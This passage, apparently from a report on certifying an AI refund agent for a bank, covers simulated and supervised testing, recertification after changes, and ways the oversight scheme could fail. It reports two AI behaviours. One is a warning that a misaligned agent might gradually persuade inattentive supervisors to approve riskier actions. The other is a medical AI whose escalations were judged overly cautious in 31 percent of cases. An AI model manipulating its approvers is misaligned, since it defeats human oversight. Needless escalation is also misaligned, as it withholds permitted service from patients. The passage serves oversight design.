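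The bank can use simulation to settle several other questions before any customer is involved. It can check that the agent doesn't pay twice when the refund system times out, that the software blocks a refund of $51, and that the off-switch works in the middle of a payment. It can compare two candidate agents and put forward the better one. It can also test the agent against thousands of simulated thieves. Even if the agent passes every simulated case, the bank still needs the 600 live cases.

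An agent that passed with an error rate of exactly 1 in 200 would still make two or three harmful errors for every 500 refunds it handled, which could be a single day's work. The regulator has to decide at the start whether that is acceptable, perhaps by measuring how often the bank's own staff make the same mistakes.

### Renewal after changes

Tuan and Sanyal would void a certificate after any change to the agent's code, its model or the ontology behind the tests. This rule is easy to enforce, but it could be unworkable with a live stage of 20 working days. If the developer adjusted the agent every two weeks, the agent would never leave supervision. Feng and colleagues also require renewal when the agent's specifications or setting change, but they would allow a faster review for minor updates. The regulator could match the retesting to the change:

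| Change | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All simulated tests and the supervised stage, shortened only if the earlier evidence still applies |
| New tool | The comparison of that tool's simulated copy with the real one, and live cases in which the agent could use it |
| Refund limit raised from $50 to $500 | The supervised stage for refunds above $50, with a stricter error limit |
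| New standing instructions to the agent | All simulated tests and a sample of supervised live cases |
| New version of the bank's refund software | The comparison of the test environment with the live desk, using the current agent |
| No known change for six months | A fresh set of paired runs, in case customers have changed |

Even a small adjustment to an AI agent can make its past record much less informative. Doctronic's physicians judged 31 percent of the AI's medical escalations overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but the newly approved cases would be ones the old system had escalated, so the old system's record of safe approvals would provide little evidence about them.

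The bank may not know about every change, because many companies use a model that runs on its developer's computers. The bank's contract with the developer should therefore fix the model version and require notice before the developer alters it. The bank could also rerun a few hundred standard cases each night and investigate if the answers suddenly shift.

### How the scheme could fail

The developer may tune the agent to the test, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly fixing the problems found in the last round of scenarios. The agent's score on familiar scenarios then rises while its score on the examiner's private ones stays the same. If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap of 99 to 91 percent, for example, would be hard to explain any other way. The examiner will need to replace the private scenarios periodically, since a developer learns something from every result it receives.

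A stale environment is easier to miss because nothing in the test looks wrong. The first sign may be a type of request that is common on the live desk but absent from the tests, such as questions about a card the bank launched last month. The bank can also repeat its comparison of the current agent's simulated and live error rates each month. If the rates used to agree but no longer do, the bank should suspend any credit for the affected tasks until it finds out why.

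When only the developer holds the data, the regulator may see a result it can't reproduce. Warning signs include runs excluded without a stated reason, totals that don't add up, and definitions of failure that change between reports. The simplest check is to have outside reviewers regrade a random sample of cases. If the developer's reviewers found one harmful error in 300 cases and the outside reviewers find six in the same 300, the trial has to start again with different reviewers.

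Supervisors may also approve decisions without really checking them. Feng and colleagues call this an open problem for agents at the approver level, and warn that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Reviewers should come under suspicion if they approve nearly everything, or if they spend four seconds on a case that requires reading two pages.

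A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the supervisors catch. The catch rate also affects how many cases the trial needs. If supervisors catch 80 percent of harmful errors, the bank needs about 750 cases without a detected error, instead of 600, to support the same claim. If they catch only half, it needs about 1,200.
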